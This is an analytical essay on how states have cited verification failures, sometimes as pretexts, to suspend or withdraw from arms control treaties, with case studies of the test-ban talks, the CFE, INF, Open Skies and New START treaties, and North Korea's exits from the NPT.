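# Pretextual claims of verification failure as a route out of arms control agreements

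## What verification is, and when a claim of failure is a pretext

Arms control agreements commit states to limit, ban or open to view some of their weapons. Most include arrangements for checking that each party complies. States that leave often complain that the checking misses something important, or that the other side blocks it or uses it to spy. Sometimes that complaint is why they leave. At other times the government wants to leave anyway, and the complaint is a pretext, a stated reason that did not motivate the decision. The same problem of telling these cases apart will arise in any agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, but that technical and political barriers would hinder verification of others. A reluctant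 party would therefore have flaws to cite.

The United States had accused Russia of building a cruise missile, the 9M729, that broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by flying too far. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile system near Moscow to prove that it kept the treaty. The United States stayed away because a parked missile does not reveal its range. Washington had said that Russia's offers merely "paid lip service" to transparency, according to AFP's *Russia wheels out key missile in bid to save US arms treaty* (2019), while a Russian deputy foreign minister called the American charges unsubstantiated. Ten days after the display, the United States gave formal notice that it was leaving the treaty.

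### Monitoring, verification and compliance

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement does, by inspection, overflight, satellite, data exchange or technical device. Verification means judging, from monitoring and any other evidence, whether the party keeps its obligations. Compliance means actually keeping those obligations. People often call the whole process "verification", which hides the point at which a government has to judge compliance. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, places that judgment at the political level. Inspectors may report an "ambiguity" but never a "violation", partly to keep their visits from turning into confrontations and partly because the rest of the evidence may be elsewhere.

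No outside body judged compliance with the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow either. Each state analysed the data itself and took its doubts to a joint commission. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) notes that the data can remain ambiguous after careful analysis and that the treaty text may not make clear which activities are banned, so compliance is nearly always a matter of judgement, and sometimes of politics.

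Inspectors also have no instrument that can prove no violation has occurred elsewhere or at another time. An inspector who finds an empty shed learns only that the shed was empty that day. Ifft calls this the familiar dilemma of not being able to prove a negative, and adds that a government that pushes the principle far enough will never resolve any compliance question.

Negotiators have therefore aimed for less than certainty. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for the Reagan administration, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave him "not perfect confidence, but high confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without the United States getting some sign of it. The working standard, as Podvig and Woolf describe it, was to detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond. By that standard, a flaw in monitoring is material if it lowers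 the chance of detecting a violation below what the parties need or have agreed. (A "material breach" is a separate legal term for a party's repudiation of a treaty or its violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose.) Whether a flaw is material can be hard to judge because someone has to decide what the parties need.

### Three inspections or seven

The talks on a nuclear test ban show how governments decide what verification requires. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a treaty against all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hard part. Seismometers could detect the shock, but in 1961 Fisk, reporting for a panel that advised the Kennedy administration, wrote in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* that there was no known way to identify an underground explosion from its seismic signals alone. The stations could identify some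 of the shocks as earthquakes. For the rest, somebody had to visit the site and look for radioactive traces, so the negotiators argued about how many visits a year the Soviet Union would have to allow.

The United States first asked for about 20 on-site inspections a year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces that figure to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. By December 1962 the Americans had come down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy complained in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that Moscow had not moved from two or three. In February 1963 the Americans lowered their figure to seven.

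Some of this movement had a technical cause. Secretary of State Dean Rusk explained to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 1963 that scientists had more than halved an earlier estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes of a given size (*Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963). With fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions, the United States could ask for fewer visits. But seismology does not explain why one event in five was the right share to begin with.

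Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the same hearing that his staff had taken an average year of about 170 suspicious events in the Soviet Union and struck out those that were too deep, or out at sea, or moved the ground the wrong way for an explosion. Between 30 and 40 remained. If 35 remained, five of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have had about a 38 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven about 70 per cent. With only one secret test, the chances would have been 9 and 20 per cent. Real inspectors would have improved their chances by going to the most suspicious sites first, but they might also have found no evidence at the site of a test. The Fisk panel thought it impossible to estimate how often an inspection would identify a test.

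Seven inspections were better than three, but no calculation shows that three were too few. Whether three were enough depends on what chance of detection would deter a Soviet planner, and on how much harm an undetected test would do. The Fisk panel called the first a judgement, one of several things that policy depended on, and left it out of its technical report. On the second, Rusk told the senators that no system could be foolproof, and that the treaty had to ensure that any undetected violation would be too small to upset the military balance. He also denied that any particular number of inspections was the key, since a hundred badly arranged visits would give no assurance. Fisher preferred seven inspections under the new proposal to a larger number under the old one, because the old one had exempted all events below seismic magnitude 4.75.

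Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, concludes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The private papers support this because they show that Washington and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, considered a compromise, which would have been harder if the numbers had been technical minimums. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser reported a complete impasse at three against seven and mentioned that Washington had considered falling back to five or six. Macmillan also hoped to settle at about five, according to his letter of March 1963 in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

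Uncertainty about detecting underground tests was also useful to people who disliked the treaty for other reasons. One way to cheat was to set off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. The Fisk panel estimated the system's abilities after four years, with the planned stations in the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain in place but the worldwide network still unfinished. It would have an even chance of locating an ordinary underground test of roughly one to three kilotons in the least favourable places. With perfect muffling, a test would have to be 270 to 1,000 kilotons for the same chance of being located. The panel noted that it had assumed this muffling without considering whether anyone could build the cavity or what it would cost. According to Daley, opponents of the ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to evasion and treated any remaining possibility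 of it as disqualifying. Muffling was a real effect, and there was real doubt about detection. But the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who raised concerns about verification, also believed that only energetic testing could keep the United States ahead in nuclear weapons, and better seismometers would presumably not have changed their minds about that.

Soviet motives were no clearer. Khrushchev said that the inspectors would be spies. Burr and Montford quote his memoirs, which say that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". These may be the same reason, worded differently for an adversary and for later readers. Wiesner could not tell at the time whether Moscow did not want a ban, was driving a hard bargain, or could not accept more than three inspections for internal political reasons. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three, according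 to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and the treaty that the three governments signed that August did not cover underground testing.

### Three questions about a claim

A state claims verification failure when it says that monitoring does not cover what the agreement is meant to protect, cannot settle a doubt about it, cannot get access to it, or gives the other side a way to work against it. Any such claim raises the questions of whether it is true, whether the flaw is material, and whether the flaw is the reason for leaving. If the claim is false, it is still useful to ask whether the flaw would have mattered had it existed.

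Whether a claim of verification failure is true, whether the failure is serious, and whether it is the real reason for leaving are separate questions. In a hypothetical case, two neighbouring states, North and South, agree to keep no more than 100 missiles each and to admit each other's inspectors ten times a year. Southern guards keep a northern team waiting at a gate for an afternoon, and the northern government announces that the South is obstructing inspections and leaves the agreement. The complaint is true, though trivial, and it is a pretext because the northern cabinet had voted months earlier to build 300 missiles.

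Now suppose the south closes its largest base, which has room for 60 hidden missiles, to inspectors for a year. That flaw is material by any standard. But if the northern cabinet had already voted to leave the agreement and would have left even with the base open, its complaint is still a pretext, though a much more convincing one.

Suppose instead that the northern cabinet wants to keep the agreement, but its analysts mistake a row of new grain silos for launchers. The ministers believe them and withdraw out of fear. Their claim is false but sincere. A state can also leave sincerely over something trivial. If the afternoon at the gate so offends the northern president that he tears up the agreement in a temper, his reason is a bad one, but it is his real reason for leaving.

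So whether a complaint is true does not settle whether a government is using it as a pretext. For example, in the early 1980s the United States found the Soviet Union building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed such radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. The violation was real, but Podvig and Woolf doubt that it had military significance, since the radar could not have contributed meaningfully to a defence of Soviet territory. The Reagan administration still pressed the complaint hard, and made it public shortly after announcing a missile defence programme that was itself incompatible with the treaty. The accusation helped to answer critics of that programme. Yet the United States did not leave the treaty at that time, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar.

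The RS-24, a Russian missile that first flew in 2007, was essentially an existing single-warhead missile fitted with several warheads. The START treaty of 1991 would normally have forbidden this change, which let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have deployed. Washington chose not to make an issue of it, and the matter ended when the treaty's joint commission agreed that Russia would mark the new missile's container with a red-painted box. How strongly a government complains about a violation is evidently a poor guide to how serious the violation is.

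### The four treaties

Most of the evidence on such claims comes from four departures between 2007 and 2023. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, capped the tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that its parties could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The parties monitored it by exchanging data and inspecting one another's sites. Russia suspended its participation in 2007. The INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. On-site inspections ended in May 2001, and after that the parties relied only on satellites and other national means.

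The Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, allowed its 34 members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of agreed resolution. It provided only for monitoring and limited no weapons. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020. New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for data exchanges, notifications and up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Many analysts had supported a new treaty to keep parts of the older START monitoring going (Woolf 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*). Russia refused inspections in 2022 and suspended the treaty in 2023. New START has since expired without a replacement (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*).

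Outsiders cannot simply look up the motive in any of these cases, because governments seldom record that a stated reason is a pretext, and ministers in one cabinet may want the same withdrawal for different reasons. Observers have to infer motive from conduct, such as whether a government would have stayed had the other side fixed the problem. *The End of the Open Skies Treaty and the Politics of Compliance* (Graef 2020) argues that American opponents of that treaty turned legitimate complaints about Russian conduct into a matter of national security, and that the withdrawal reflected bad relations with Moscow and President Trump's contempt for the liberal international order. Western critics have made similar arguments about Russia's grounds for suspending the CFE Treaty and New START.

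## How states leave treaties, and why they give reasons

Most arms control treaties have a withdrawal clause that lets a party leave lawfully after giving notice. A state that wants to end its obligations therefore does not need to violate them, but it usually has to state its reasons for leaving.

### From decision to departure

The CFE Treaty (text published by the Federation of American Scientists) lets a party withdraw if that party "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must notify every other party and the Netherlands, which keeps the treaty's official papers as its depositary, at least 150 days before withdrawing, and the notice must name the extraordinary events. The Dutch government must open a conference of the parties to consider the withdrawal within 21 days of receiving the notice, which leaves the others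 at least 129 days to persuade the state to stay. When the notice period ends, so do that state's limits, data exchanges and inspections, and the treaty continues among the others.

The INF Treaty, which FAS also publishes, sets the same test for withdrawal in the same words. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty* shows that New START does too. Each treaty set up a standing two-party commission rather than providing for a conference, and the INF parties agreed to meet in theirs whenever either one asked. Because each treaty had only two parties, one party's withdrawal was enough to end it.

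Open Skies is the exception, because its parties may withdraw without meeting any test. FAS's *Article XIII*, a commentary on the later articles, confirms that a departing state need not explain itself. Presumably the drafters were less worried about withdrawal because a state that left Open Skies gained no freedom to build weapons. The treaty does require a conference after a party gives notice. According to Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question* (2020), the United States gave notice on 22 May 2020 and was due out on 22 November, so the conference had to open between 21 June and 21 July.

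| Treaty | What the departing state must find | Minimum notice | Must it give reasons? | Conference of the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE | Extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | 150 days | Yes | Within 21 days of notice |
| INF | The same | Six months | Yes | None |
| Open Skies | Nothing | Six months | No | 30 to 60 days after notice |
| New START | The same as CFE and INF | Three months | Yes | None |

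The CFE Treaty also has a second, more specific ground for leaving. A party may withdraw if another party builds up tanks, aircraft or other weapons that fall outside the treaty's limits, to the point of an obvious threat to the balance of forces. Outsiders could at least count these weapons, but they have nothing comparable to count when a government cites its supreme interests.

None of the four treaties gives anyone the power to reject a statement of reasons. The two conferences may only "consider" a withdrawal. The CFE and Open Skies consultative commissions decide by consensus, which both treaties define as the absence of any objection, so a withdrawing state, still a party during its notice period, could block a finding against itself. Hollis (2007), in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*, concludes that without an agreed third party to review them, "extraordinary events" will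 remain mainly a political matter. Lawyers have proposed giving this role to the UN Security Council or another body, but the parties to these treaties never did so.

### Stopping without leaving

Withdrawal ends a state's membership in a treaty, and the state must consent to the treaty again to rejoin. Suspension stops performance while the state remains a party. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of these rules, a valid suspension releases the suspending state and the other parties from their obligations to each other while it lasts. They must still refrain from acts that would obstruct a return to the treaty. Hollis notes that lawyers have hardly explored this duty. If it forbids a state to build beyond the treaty's limits, suspension frees the state from little except its transparency obligations. If it allows such building, suspension is hard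 to distinguish from withdrawal.

Russia apparently relied on the CFE Treaty's exit clause to suspend its participation in 2007, although the clause mentions only withdrawal. It is uncertain whether a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend. Hollis gives the argument that it does, which is that suspension damages a treaty less, so a state entitled to withdraw should also be free to suspend. However, the Vienna Convention deals with the two in separate articles and nowhere suggests that one can substitute for the other. The Convention does allow suspension on some other grounds regardless of the treaty's terms, including another party's material breach, but these are hard to establish.

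A state can also defeat the purpose of the waiting period by suspending its participation in the treaty. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice under the INF Treaty and suspended its participation the same day, and Russia suspended too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The two governments could still talk about saving the treaty during those six months, but neither was carrying it out.

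Russia suspended New START in February 2023 but remained a party for nearly three years, until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026). The Russian International Affairs Council observes that, without inspections or data exchange, the treaty amounted only to good-faith promises to respect the numerical limits. Suspending a treaty in this way also gives the other side a real verification failure to complain about, whether or not the suspending state's own complaint has merit.

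### North Korea, 1993 and 2003

North Korea used both methods with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The NPT's withdrawal clause resembles the others and requires three months' notice, but the notice must also go to the UN Security Council. The drafters wanted to give the Council time to deal with a withdrawal that might threaten peace, according to *NPT Withdrawal*, an article from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford.

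North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its inspection agreement came into force only in April 1992. The IAEA made six inspection visits in the next ten months. North Korea's account of the spent reactor fuel it had reprocessed, a step that separates out plutonium, did not match what the inspectors found. The IAEA told North Korea's atomic energy minister that the mismatch needed urgent explanation and asked for samples from the underground level of a building IAEA officials had visited in September. In February 1993 the IAEA's governing board called for "special inspections" of two sites that North Korea described as military.

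On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave. It complained about Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and said the inspectors were biased. KCNA (2003), the state news agency, later expanded on the second complaint. In its account, IAEA officials passed inspection results to Washington, the United States invented the inconsistencies, and the agency then demanded access based on American intelligence. KCNA said that accepting this demand would have legalised reconnaissance by an enemy.

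Part of this complaint is plausible, since a country still formally at war with the United States had reason to worry about who would learn what the inspectors saw. But even if American intelligence did direct the inspectors to the two sites, that would not explain why the fuel figures disagreed. KCNA simply asserts that North Korea had cleared the matter up.

On 1 April 1993 the three depositaries of the NPT, Russia, Britain and the United States, publicly questioned whether North Korea's reasons for withdrawing amounted to extraordinary events relating to the treaty's subject. Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar (1993) sent the statement to the Conference on Disarmament in *Letter Dated 2 April 1993 Addressed to the Secretary-General*. The three governments recalled that they had given North Korea security assurances, which partly answered its complaint about the military exercise. They responded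 to the charge that the IAEA was biased only by declaring strong support for the agency. Bunn and Timerbaev, who had helped to negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, later questioned the reasons more sharply, asking how one military exercise among many, or an alleged lack of impartiality, could jeopardise a country's supreme interests.

The doubt had no legal effect. Most of the Security Council seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China objected, and the Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. Shortly before the withdrawal notice ran out, American and North Korean diplomats met in New York. Quinones, who took notes for the American side, recalls in *VOA Note #13* (2008) that Washington feared other states would follow North Korea out. On 11 June, the last day,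 a North Korean delegate suggested that his government "suspend" its withdrawal. The Americans accepted in return for a promise to maintain full inspections.

Suspension meant something different here from what it meant in the CFE and New START cases. North Korea was suspending its withdrawal, which in the American view left its obligations fully in force. But in PA-X's text of the joint statement, North Korea decided "unilaterally to suspend as long as it considers necessary" the effect of its withdrawal, and the statement also refers to the "impartial" application of inspections. North Korea used both phrases to make its complaint about the inspectors a standing reason to limit inspections without leaving the treaty. In September its atomic energy minister told the IAEA that, with the withdrawal only suspended, it was "more than enough" to let inspectors maintain and replace their equipment.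 According to the United Nations' record of his message, any wider access would depend on how the agency's partiality was resolved. KCNA said that the country now had a "unique status" and that its inspection agreement had been virtually suspended since 12 June.

After the press conference on 11 June, the chief North Korean negotiator, Kang Sok-ju, told his American counterpart privately that the military would never accept special inspections, and asked him not to use the term again. This suggests that North Korea really did object to opening the two sites, but it does not show that the alleged bias was the reason. The complaint may have been a pretext, since a government with undeclared plutonium would have wanted to keep the sites shut whoever the inspectors were.

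The arrangement lasted almost a decade, with help from a 1994 agreement under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two modern reactors. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium and stopped the oil. North Korea restarted the plants and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal had "automatic and immediate" effect, complaining that the IAEA was a tool of American hostility. In the same statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*, it denied any intention of producing nuclear weapons, but it has since conducted six nuclear tests.

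North Korea reasoned that it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal with one day of notice left, so it needed only one more day. Its UN ambassador gave 11 January as the date of departure, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003). Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, replied that a withdrawal took three months. Bunn and Timerbaev pointed out that North Korea's 2003 complaints, that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was planning a pre-emptive strike, were not in the 1993 notice. North Korea therefore had to either start a new notice period for the new reasons or show that the old reasons justified leaving ten years later.

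Nobody ruled on North Korea's withdrawal. The depositaries had made a joint statement in 1993, but this time they did not agree on how to treat North Korea's status once three months had passed, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats*. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* reports a general view that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, but cites no formal statement to support it. Governments were still disputing this at the 2026 NPT review meeting, while North Korea insisted that the treaty did not bind it, SpaceWar reported.

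### Why give reasons that no court will test

A legal duty to give reasons cannot fully explain why states give them. The Open Skies Treaty did not require a withdrawing state to give reasons, but the Trump administration still blamed Russian violations when it withdrew the United States. Its explanation was evidently meant for people other than treaty lawyers.

Some of the other parties to the Open Skies Treaty were US allies. The United States had shared observation flights with smaller European countries, and Arms Control Wonk's *Adieu, Open Skies?* lists closer ties with NATO among the treaty's benefits. A government that ends such a benefit for its allies would rather blame an adversary than say it had lost interest.

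Legislatures are another audience for a state's reasons, and sometimes they have formal powers. In December 2019 Congress passed a law requiring 120 days' notice before any announcement of withdrawal from Open Skies, but the administration disregarded it. In Russia the president may suspend certain treaties in urgent cases but, as Hollis explains, must send parliament a draft law on the suspension, and the treaty resumes if the lower house rejects it. This is a small hurdle when parliament is compliant, but the president still has to give a reason for the suspension.

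The other parties can respond to a bad reason by condemning it, penalizing the state that gave it, or leaving too. They are often slow to do so, and a government that expects to leave treaties itself has an interest in letting weak reasons pass. In 2007 Washington expressed only disappointment when Russia suspended the CFE Treaty. Hollis suggested in *Russian Treaty Lawyers Work Lots of Overtime* (Opinio Juris) that Washington did not want to narrow an exit right it had recently used to leave the ABM Treaty.

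Governments may also give reasons with the next agreement in mind. North Korea's 2003 statement blamed the IAEA and the United States, then offered to prove through a separate arrangement with Washington that it was making no bombs. Because it blamed a particular inspectorate rather than rejecting all inspection, it could still offer inspection in return for a new deal on better terms.

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the American international law scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945, which showed that leaving was more common than most lawyers had supposed. He described exit clauses as a kind of insurance. States cannot foresee how a treaty will turn out, so they join more readily and promise more if they can get out of a bad bargain. An exit clause also gives them leverage, because a state that can credibly threaten to leave has a better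 chance of getting the treaty changed. But easy exit tempts states to leave when keeping their promises becomes inconvenient. Notice periods and similar conditions make leaving harder, and drafters have to make them strict enough for the promises to mean something without deterring states from joining.

North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal is consistent with the claim that threatening to leave a treaty gives a state leverage. Within three months it had brought the United States into direct talks and produced a joint statement with assurances against the use of force. In January 2003 the White House spokesman complained of North Korea's approach that "the worse they act, the more they get". The 1993 case also shows a flaw in comparing exit clauses to insurance. An insurer inspects the damage before paying a claim, but a treaty party certifies its own loss, so the same clause covers a state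 that has suffered an unforeseen shock and a state where inspectors are about to find something. Helfer's count includes treaties of every kind, and few of those withdrawals concerned weapons. A single opportunistic exit may do more harm than many routine ones if the departing state can use the notice period to prepare a weapon.

Ryan Goodman, another American international lawyer, argues in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (2006) that a pretext can constrain the government that uses it. He was answering a common objection to legalising wars to stop atrocities, that aggressors would use the permission as a pretext. Once leaders have told their public that a war is about rescuing civilians, people judge the war by that aim, and the leaders find it harder to escalate for other purposes. Disputes over the treatment of civilians may also be easier to settle than disputes over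 territory. So requiring governments to offer a humanitarian justification could, on balance, make aggressive war less likely.

Goodman was writing about war, but his argument applies fairly well to treaty exits. A government that says it is leaving because inspectors are biased has told everyone what would have to change for it to stay. If the other parties replace the inspectors, the government must either stay or publicly give a new reason for leaving. Something like this happened in June 1993, when North Korea halted its exit after Washington offered assurances against using force and accepted the word "impartial".

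North Korea maintained the complaint for as long as it was useful, then left the treaty in 2003 on partly new grounds. The change did it little harm at home, where no free press or opposition could point it out. Goodman's mechanism seems to work only where the public can embarrass its leaders, and even then the leaders can choose a grievance too vague to remedy. A pretext may also make a later agreement harder to reach, because officials who have spent years telling their own army that inspectors are enemy spies may have convinced it.

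## The claim that a treaty no longer covers what matters: Russia and the CFE Treaty

Russia's complaints about the CFE Treaty in 2007 were more specific than North Korea's complaint about biased inspectors, and some of them were true. Moscow argued that the treaty sorted countries into alliances that no longer existed and left other countries out, and that complying with it therefore no longer protected Russia. Russia ended inspection visits even though it did not argue that the inspectors had missed anything.

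### Ceilings, flanks and inspections

All the states that signed the treaty in November 1990 belonged to NATO or the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each group had the same ceilings, which its members divided among themselves. The treaty also capped the land weapons each group could keep on the "flanks", the northern and southern edges of the treaty's area, so that neither could gather an overwhelming force against a state such as Norway or Turkey. *The Future of the CFE Regime* (Rydmark, 2010) gives the figures, including the share of the flank allowance that fell to Russia when the Soviet Union broke up.

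| Weapon | Ceiling for each group | Of which on the flanks | Russia's share of the flanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 4,700 | 1,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 5,900 | 1,380 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 6,000 | 1,680 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | No limit | No limit |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | No limit | No limit |

The Soviet Union was the only state to accept regional limits inside its own territory. Its planners expected any decisive fighting to take place in Central Europe, so limits on the flanks seemed a minor concession. They became a serious constraint in 1994, when Russia went to war in Chechnya, on the southern flank. In 1996 the parties made the flank zone smaller, which gave Russia more room. Russia sent more weapons there in 1999 for a second Chechen war. According to Lachowski (2008), in *Conventional arms control*, it had been in formal breach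 of the 1996 arrangement since 31 May 1999.

The parties exchanged data every December on the weapons the treaty limited and notified one another of changes during the year. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, they carried out about 6,000 inspections through 2008.

### The Istanbul bargain

The Warsaw Pact dissolved before the CFE Treaty came into force. Its former members in Central Europe then began to join NATO, while their tanks still counted toward the ceiling for Russia's group. In November 1999, at a summit in Istanbul, the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the group ceilings with national and territorial ones. The adapted treaty allowed other European states to join, which the original did not, and barred any state from stationing forces in another without the host's consent.

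At the same summit Russia promised to remove its forces from Moldova by the end of 2002 and to leave two bases in Georgia, Vaziani and Gudauta, by July 2001. It did not fully keep either promise. NATO governments refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept both, partly so that Georgia and Moldova would not feel abandoned. Russia ratified it in 2004 and argued that its political promises about troops had no legal connection to the treaty.

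NATO had a case, because Russian troops in Moldova without its consent would have broken a central rule of the adapted treaty as soon as it took effect. Russia had a case too. Lachowski records that by 2001 it had removed its tanks and other weapons limited by the treaty from Moldova. It left a garrison of about 1,300 and some 20,000 tonnes of ammunition, neither of which the CFE Treaty limited. NATO was therefore holding up new limits on heavy weapons because of a force that had no such weapons. Meanwhile, the old treaty stayed in force with the faults that all parties had agreed to correct.

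### The six circumstances

When Russia announced its suspension in July 2007, the Kremlin listed six "exceptional circumstances". SRB Podcast (2007), a blog on Russian affairs, reproduced the list, and Rydmark explains the reasoning behind it. In plainer words, the complaints were:

1. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovakia had joined NATO without formally leaving the treaty's eastern group.
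2. After this enlargement, the NATO members in the treaty exceeded the limits for a single group.
3. The United States planned to station forces in Bulgaria and Romania, which would worsen the imbalance.
4. NATO states had not ratified the adapted treaty promptly, as they had promised in Istanbul.
5. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia had not adjusted their territorial ceilings, as they had also promised.
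6. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were outside the treaty, so nothing limited the weapons that they or their allies could keep there.

Russia did not claim in any of the six complaints, or in the longer Foreign Ministry statement that its ambassador circulated at the Conference on Disarmament (Loshchinin (2007), in *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*), that inspections were unreliable, that NATO states had obstructed them or that inspectors had abused them. The complaint about the Baltic states comes closest, because they were outside the treaty and so not subject to its inspections or its limits.

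According to the same Foreign Ministry statement, suspension meant a halt to the supply of information and to "the hosting and conduct of inspections", so Russia also gave up its own right to inspect others. Bulgaria and Romania were parties to the treaty, and Russia could use inspections there to learn what the Americans had brought in. By suspending the treaty, Russia lost this way of checking one of its own complaints and gained no view into the Baltic states in return.

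### From the April speech to the December halt

Russia had already made most of these complaints in March 2007 in the treaty's Joint Consultative Group in Vienna. It also asked NATO to say what it meant by "full implementation" of the Istanbul promises. This was a fair question, since NATO was holding Russia to a condition that NATO itself interpreted.

On 26 April President Putin told the Russian parliament that he thought it expedient to declare a moratorium on the treaty. By then Moscow and Washington were also quarrelling over an American plan to put missile interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia takes harder line in missile row with US* quotes Putin linking the moratorium to the missile plan with the words "In this connection". In the quotation published by the broadcaster RFE/RL, the moratorium follows from a different grievance,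 that new NATO members such as Slovakia and the Baltic states had stayed out of the treaty. Slovakia had in fact been a party since 1993, as the Dutch government's treaty database shows (Verdragenbank's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*).

It was unclear what the moratorium meant. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov spoke the same day of an imminent withdrawal if the West ignored Russia's concerns. But according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Casts Doubt on Conventional Arms Pact*, Russia kept sending notifications and agreed to an inspection, and its officials denied any link with the interceptors.

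At the end of May, Russia called an extraordinary conference of the parties, which met in Vienna in mid-June. Its delegation proposed a timetable under which the six former Warsaw Pact states would change groups by October, the Baltic states would join by March 2008, and the adapted treaty would apply at least provisionally by July 2008. The timetable also included an end to the flank limits. NATO offered its own text, which 25 of the 30 parties supported according to a NATO statement (2007), but the conference could not agree on a final document.

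Soon afterwards Russia began turning away NATO inspectors, citing the treaty's force majeure provisions, which excuse a party when events beyond its control prevent it from acting. It let inspectors in again a few days later. Because the refusals followed a failed conference and ended so quickly, they look more like a political signal than a response to a physical obstacle. This was the only point in the sequence at which Russia gave a reason specific to inspections, and the reason was about its own ability to host them.

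Putin signed the decree on 13 July, and Russia notified the other parties the next day. The suspension would begin 150 days later, on 12 December. Before then, diplomats met at Bad Saarow near Berlin at the start of October, in Moscow on 12 October, in Paris in early November and in Madrid at the end of that month. Both houses of the Russian parliament voted unanimously for suspension during these talks. In mid-November one European official who followed the talks told Arms Control Today that Russia did not seem to be looking for a way out (*Europe Eager to Preserve CFE Treaty*).

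The suspension began at midnight on 12 December. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2007) announced that no limits would bind Russia while it lasted, but that Russia had no plans for a massive build-up. *Russia Unflinching on CFE Treaty Suspension* (Boese, 2008) reported that several NATO members tested the suspension in the following months by asking to inspect sites in Russia, and that Moscow refused every request.

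### How much of the complaint was true

Russia was right that the treaty did not cover the Baltic states. The treaty had applied to their territory in the Soviet period, but they left its framework when they became independent in 1991. When they joined NATO in 2004, the alliance had members on Russia's border with no CFE limits. Slovenia also joined without CFE limits, but it is much further from Russia. Russia was also right that NATO states had promised to ratify the adapted treaty and had not.

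The charge that NATO exceeded its limits is weaker. In January 2007 NATO's 22 members in the treaty declared 61,281 limited weapons between them, according to the Arms Control Association. The ceilings for one group in the table above add up to 78,800, so even if all 22 had counted as a single group, they would have been about 17,500 weapons under its combined ceiling. Their combined entitlement, 101,697, did exceed 78,800, because the newer members had kept their shares of the old eastern allowance. Russia could reasonably worry about that unused room. But its Foreign Ministry stated that the countries of the alliance "have exceeded the limits", which was untrue of their total holdings. The total does not show whether they exceeded the limits for particular types of weapon or on the flanks, where Russia thought the excess was worst.

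This also involved a legal dispute over whether NATO's new members belonged to the treaty's western group. The treaty described that group as the states that had "signed or acceded to" NATO's founding treaty, and the new members had since acceded to it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) calls Russia's argument false, because the ceilings applied to the western group, which never included the newer NATO members. Russia's own list of complaints also suggests this, since it objected first that six countries had not moved to the western group, and then that the group was too large because they were in it.

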